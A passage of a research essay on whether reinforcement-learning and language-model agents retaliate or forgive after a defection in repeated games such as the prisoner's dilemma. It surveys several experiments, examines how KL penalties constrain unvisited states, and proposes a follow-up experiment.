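In the fifth run, one agent regularly left some food for a second agent and then traded undisturbed with a third. Garbus and Pollack took control of the first agent and withheld the gift. The second agent then blocked the trade by stepping onto the cells the traders needed, and took some of the food on offer. Withholding the gift therefore hurt the first agent, as retaliation would. But blocking also gave the second agent a chance to steal, and it had probably practiced this before the gifts began.

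### A punishment that disappears and returns

Bertrand and colleagues' deep Q-learning experiment is the closest to the tabular proofs, and it shows how the response at each state changes during training. Two copies of a small network played the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3.6, T = 3.8, P = 2 and S = 1.8. The network first trained against a random opponent, which taught it to defect everywhere. The copies then played each other for about 10,000 iterations, while exploration fell quickly from 50 percent to 1 percent. Bertrand and colleagues recorded how often the agent cooperated in each of the four states across five random seeds.

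In the tabular proof without exploration, the action at CD never changes, but in the network it changed twice. The agents began to cooperate first at CD, then at DD and finally at CC. Around iteration 6,000 they went back to defecting at CD, which completed the Pavlov strategy. The network therefore lost the punishment it had inherited from the random opponent and later learned a new one.

The agents were already cooperating at CC when the punishment returned, so the threat of punishment cannot be what first led them to cooperate. Before then, a lone defector would have gone unpunished. With the discount factor of 0.8 listed for this experiment, always defecting against a partner who cooperates at both CC and CD is worth 19, compared with 18 for mutual cooperation. But the copies share a network, so neither could have kept this advantage for long, just as with a shared table.

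The agents probably learned the new punishment from recent experience. The training batch contains 16,384 experiences, more than the number of iterations, so each iteration must produce many rounds of play. If each iteration produces one batch, a cooperating pair that explores 1 percent of the time still reaches CD about 160 times per iteration. The replay buffer holds a million experiences, or about 61 iterations of play at that rate, so the games against the random opponent would have left the buffer thousands of iterations before the punishment returned.

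As in the tabular example, such experience favors defecting at CD once the agents have learned the rest of Pavlov. The agent's partner is about to defect again, so defecting too is the fastest way back to mutual cooperation, and the agent needs no separate reason to punish. This explanation also fits the order of events, since the agents learned to cooperate at DD before they went back to defecting at CD.

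Because the agents keep exploring, this experiment cannot show what a network does in a punishment state it never visits. To test that, researchers could switch exploration off as soon as the agents cooperate at CC and track the network's output at CD from then on. They could repeat the run with other input encodings and network sizes. Frick varied the settings of soft actor-critic and tried other deep algorithms, and found that this mainly changed how many pairs made undercutting unprofitable.

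The table compares the main experiments by what the agents had experienced before the test.

| Experiment | Algorithm | Earlier experience of such defections | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick, price cuts | Soft actor-critic | Small cuts throughout training; large cuts mostly early, but kept in the replay buffer | Price cut and gradual return in the 36% of tests where undercutting did not pay; often weak or absent in the others |
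| Frick, price cuts | PPO | Probably few low prices, and no stored data | None; prices stay high whatever the rival does |
| Garbus and Pollack, cheating partners | PPO with memory | Probably frequent, through random actions | Withdrawal of the offer in every pair |
| Garbus and Pollack, thefts by outsiders | PPO with memory | Probably different in each run | Incoherent, from no defense to refusing all further trade |
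| Bertrand and colleagues, defection at CD | Deep Q-learning | Frequent against a random opponent, then through 1% exploration | One round of defection, then cooperation (Pavlov) |

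## Language-model agents: pretraining as the starting point

A language model has a response to defection before it earns its first reward in a game. It has learned to continue human text, some of which discusses revenge, forgiveness and the prisoner's dilemma. Its developers have usually also trained it to follow instructions. This initial policy has the same role as the starting values in a table, but nobody sets it directly, and it can differ from state to state.

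For a pretrained language model, "never visited in training" has to mean never visited during reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) assume that their models' pretraining data probably covered the prisoner's dilemma, so they leave out the game's name and label the moves A and B. There are also many more states, because the prompt often lists several past rounds. Two players' moves over ten rounds can combine in 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways, and only one of these is unbroken cooperation.

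### One defection in a repeated game

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history, named the moves F and J, and asked for a single letter. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine of those rounds, and changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency made no difference.

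GPT-4's defections in the original test resemble grim trigger, but they need not have been punishment. When Akata and colleagues changed the prompt to tell GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, so it was willing to exploit a partner it expected to cooperate. Defecting throughout is also the standard game-theoretic solution when both players know which round is the last. In a third version, they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it returned to cooperation in round 3. That change is reasonable, because an accidental defection is weak evidence of what the partner will do next.

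Other models of that period were milder. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do.

Newer models also differ from one another. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in 30-round games, 50 against each of four scripted opponents. They measured how much less often a model cooperated at CD than at CC. Instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating after the opponent had exploited them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, tended to favor immediate payoffs. A short reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal. But the measure captures only the first response to exploitation. The drop is 1 for grim trigger, tit-for-tat and Pavlov, although only grim trigger never forgives, and 0 for an agent that always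 cooperates.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B through 50 games against each of five scripted opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds. The prompt showed the last ten, and the model was told only that play would probably continue. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured the model's estimate of which opponent it faced and how likely the model was to defect. The estimate of the opponent generally settled before the choice of move.

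Against tit-for-tat, the model had misidentified its partner by the end of its reasoning in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6 percent of those cases, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning and then changed its mind. As mutual defections filled the history, it increasingly believed that its partner always defects, and its own probability of defecting rose above one half. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat partner and one that always defects produce identical histories. The tit-for-tat partner defects only because the model does, but the model cannot find this out without cooperating. Its mistaken belief can therefore persist in a self-confirming equilibrium.

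The model could find out whether its partner is playing tit-for-tat by cooperating twice. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and 20 rounds left, this loses 2 points against a partner that always defects. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in all 20 rounds gains 37 points over continued defection. Trying to cooperate therefore raises the expected payoff if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 5 percent. Continued defection here hurts the partner, but it results from a wrong inference and also hurts the model.

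A test with more than two actions lets us compare an agent's reply with the one that would maximize its immediate profit. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose an amount, and an agent's profit rises with its own amount at the rate 15 − 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is its own amount and x₂ is the other's. Joint profit is therefore highest when both choose 3.75. In round 6 the experimenters set one agent's amount to 5.625, the most profitable one-round deviation from 3.75, and the other agent chose 5.0. The reply that maximizes immediate profit is 4.69, so only the last 0.31 counts as punishment beyond self-interest. In round 7 they lowered the first agent's amount to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75, although 6.25 would have earned it more in that round. The second agent gave up profit to forgive, but this is a single demonstration, and it followed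 a conciliatory move rather than a return to the old amount.

### Letters that should not matter

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) provide the clearest measurements by state in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt included these payoffs and the last round's moves, and the model had to answer with one letter. Before any reinforcement learning, they calculated the model's answers for all 325 pairs of capital letters. The table shows three of these pairs, with the letter for cooperation first. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, give a partner's long-run average payoff per round against this untrained policy.

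| Letters | Cooperation at CC | CD | DC | DD | Partner who always cooperates earns | Partner who always defects earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 2.59 | 3.58 |
| N, Y | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.45 | 3.57 |
| I, X | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 2.47 |

The model does not retaliate with any of these pairs. With N and Y or with I and X, it is much more likely to cooperate after its partner has exploited it than after mutual cooperation. With N and Y, it would in the long run cooperate 86 percent of the time with a partner that always defects, but only 48 percent of the time with one that always cooperates.

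The letters seem to produce much of this pattern. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used N and Y in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating. The probability of choosing N was again lowest, at 0.32, after both players had chosen N. It was between 0.56 and 0.66 in the other three states. They also picked the three pairs in the table because the answers came closest to a constant 75, 50 or 25 percent. Most other pairs probably produce responses that vary more from state to state or lie further from these targets.

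Such responses are incoherent, because an arbitrary choice of letters changes how the model treats a defector. GPT-4's response to the sentence about mistakes is different, because that sentence contains relevant information about the partner. GPT-4 was also stable when its letters changed, so not all language models are incoherent in this way. Language is another irrelevant feature that can affect behavior. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

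The way researchers handle unusable answers can also make a model appear to retaliate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test that varies the agents' personas, the instructions and the format of the history in the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. If a model twice fails to give a readable move, the program records a defection. A model that became confused after its partner defected would then appear to be punishing the partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues instead exclude rounds with unusable answers from their evaluation.

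### What the KL penalty covers

Reinforcement learning can change all of these responses. To keep a model close to its original behavior, developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Piche and colleagues compute it as follows, apart from a correction for slightly outdated samples:

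$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\tau\in B}\;\sum_{i\in I(\tau)}\bigl(r_i-1-\log r_i\bigr),\qquad r_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The token y_i is a word or part of a word, and y_{<i} is all the text before it. B is a batch of sampled games, I(τ) picks out the tokens the agent wrote in game τ, N is the number of such tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket, averaged over the answers the model might give, equals the KL divergence for that text.

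All the preceding text in this sum comes from games the agents played. If they cooperated in every round, none of it contains a defection, so the penalty is the same whether the model would retaliate, forgive or choose at random after one. The penalty constrains those responses only indirectly, by limiting changes to the model's behavior at CC that could also alter how it responds to a defection.

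A penalty on divergence from the original model can miss a large change in a state that agents never visit. Suppose the original model cooperates with probability 0.7 at CC and 0.2 at CD, so it usually retaliates, and training raises the probability at CC to 0.99. As in the earlier logistic policies, let each probability depend on a score, and let 80 percent of the change in the score at CC spread to CD. The model then cooperates at CD with probability 0.83, so it now usually forgives. Its divergence from the original is 0.31 at CC and 0.93 at CD, but if agents visit only CC, the penalty counts only the 0.31. The model would still usually defect at CD only if less than 37 percent of the change spread there.

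The penalty could cover CD if developers also computed it on stored prompts that contain a defection, much as Tang and Berseth compute theirs on a second batch of past states.

In the available experiments, the penalty was often weak or absent. Piche and colleagues set λ to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.001 in two negotiation games. Garcia Segura and colleagues started at 0.2 and adjusted the strength automatically toward a target divergence of 6. But their agents answer with a single letter, and raising an answer's probability from 10 percent to near certainty produces a divergence of only about 2.3. The measured divergence would then stay below the target, and the automatic adjustment would weaken the penalty.

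### Reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two models to maximize their own payoffs, all five runs ended in mutual defection. Piche and colleagues found the same with several families of models in ten-round games, although all of them initially cooperated at least some of the time. One possible reason is that, against each of the three untrained policies in the table above, a partner earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating. By the end of these runs, both agents usually defect, so they seldom visit CC.

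When the order of the moves in the prompt was reversed, about 99 percent of rounds began as mutual cooperation in experiments where one of the two agents learned to influence the other's training. In some runs the policies never changed. These agents inherited cooperation from pretraining and had almost no experience of defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues then added a bonus for randomness to make the agents explore, but did not test how the unchanged agents would have responded to a defection.

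Piche and colleagues did obtain retaliation with a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, the agent's own advantage A¹ in round *t* (its return relative to the average) determines how strongly an update encourages its move. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage A²:

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The sum covers the agent's earlier rounds and gives recent ones more weight. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative, and the added term discourages moves that help the agent's partner. If the agent has done well, the term encourages them. The factor β sets how strong this effect is.

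In most of the eight runs, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with an agent that always defected after losing the first round to it. In one example game, the agent defected after its partner defected and cooperated again once its partner did. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against frozen ones, a harder test than a single forced defection. The new agents learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents but to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training.

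The agents encountered defections during reinforcement learning, so their retaliation was not simply carried over from pretraining. They played about half of their games against earlier versions of themselves and received a small bonus for randomness. But if the agents cooperated throughout a batch, all advantages would be zero, as in Tran and Yu's groups of identical sessions, and training would stop maintaining the retaliation it had taught.

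Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, show that an agent's behavior can change in states that training visits but does not reward. One of their rewards penalizes an agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, but favors neither move after a partner's defection. Training episodes started from random states, so the agent did experience such defections. It gradually became more cooperative after them, probably because of what it learned in the states where the penalty applied.

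This change did not produce a stable rule of forgiveness. When Tennant and colleagues gave the moves new labels, the agent mostly defected after a defection. When they kept the old labels but swapped their meanings, its behavior reversed, which suggests it had partly learned to prefer a label. *MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the situations used to test generalization were too similar to the training games.

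The effects of training can also extend much further. In *Pedagogical Games*, fine-tuning on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred only when training included repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. The kind of game therefore affects the model's behavior in situations that were not part of its reinforcement learning.

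### Separating visited from unvisited histories

The training studies by Garcia Segura and colleagues, Piche and colleagues, and Tennant and colleagues do not compare responses to histories visited during reinforcement learning with responses to unvisited ones, or report cooperation rates in all four states both before and after training. Tennant and colleagues would have had difficulty measuring a baseline because the original model gave too few usable answers.

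An experiment could make the comparison by training on single decisions instead of whole games. The researchers would first record a model's probability of cooperating at CC, CD, DC and DD under many pairs of letters. They would then show it only prompts that describe mutual cooperation and reward it for cooperating. No game would continue from its answer, so a mistaken defection could not lead to another state. The model could still learn from the reward at CC, but it would never visit CD, DC or DD during training.

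A second group of models would receive the same training plus a small share of CD prompts, with no reward for either move. The KL penalty would apply at CD without any incentive to change the response. A third group would continue games from CD against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, so the model could learn what retaliation and forgiveness earn. Each group would need several training runs, some with the penalty and some without.

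If the original response at CD persisted in the first group, pretraining would be determining behavior there. If it moved toward cooperation along with the response at CC, the change would be due to shared parameters. If the response changed less in the second group, but only when the penalty was on, that would show that the penalty preserves a response once training samples the state. Repeating the measurements with new letters would show whether the model had learned a response to defection or only a preference for a letter.
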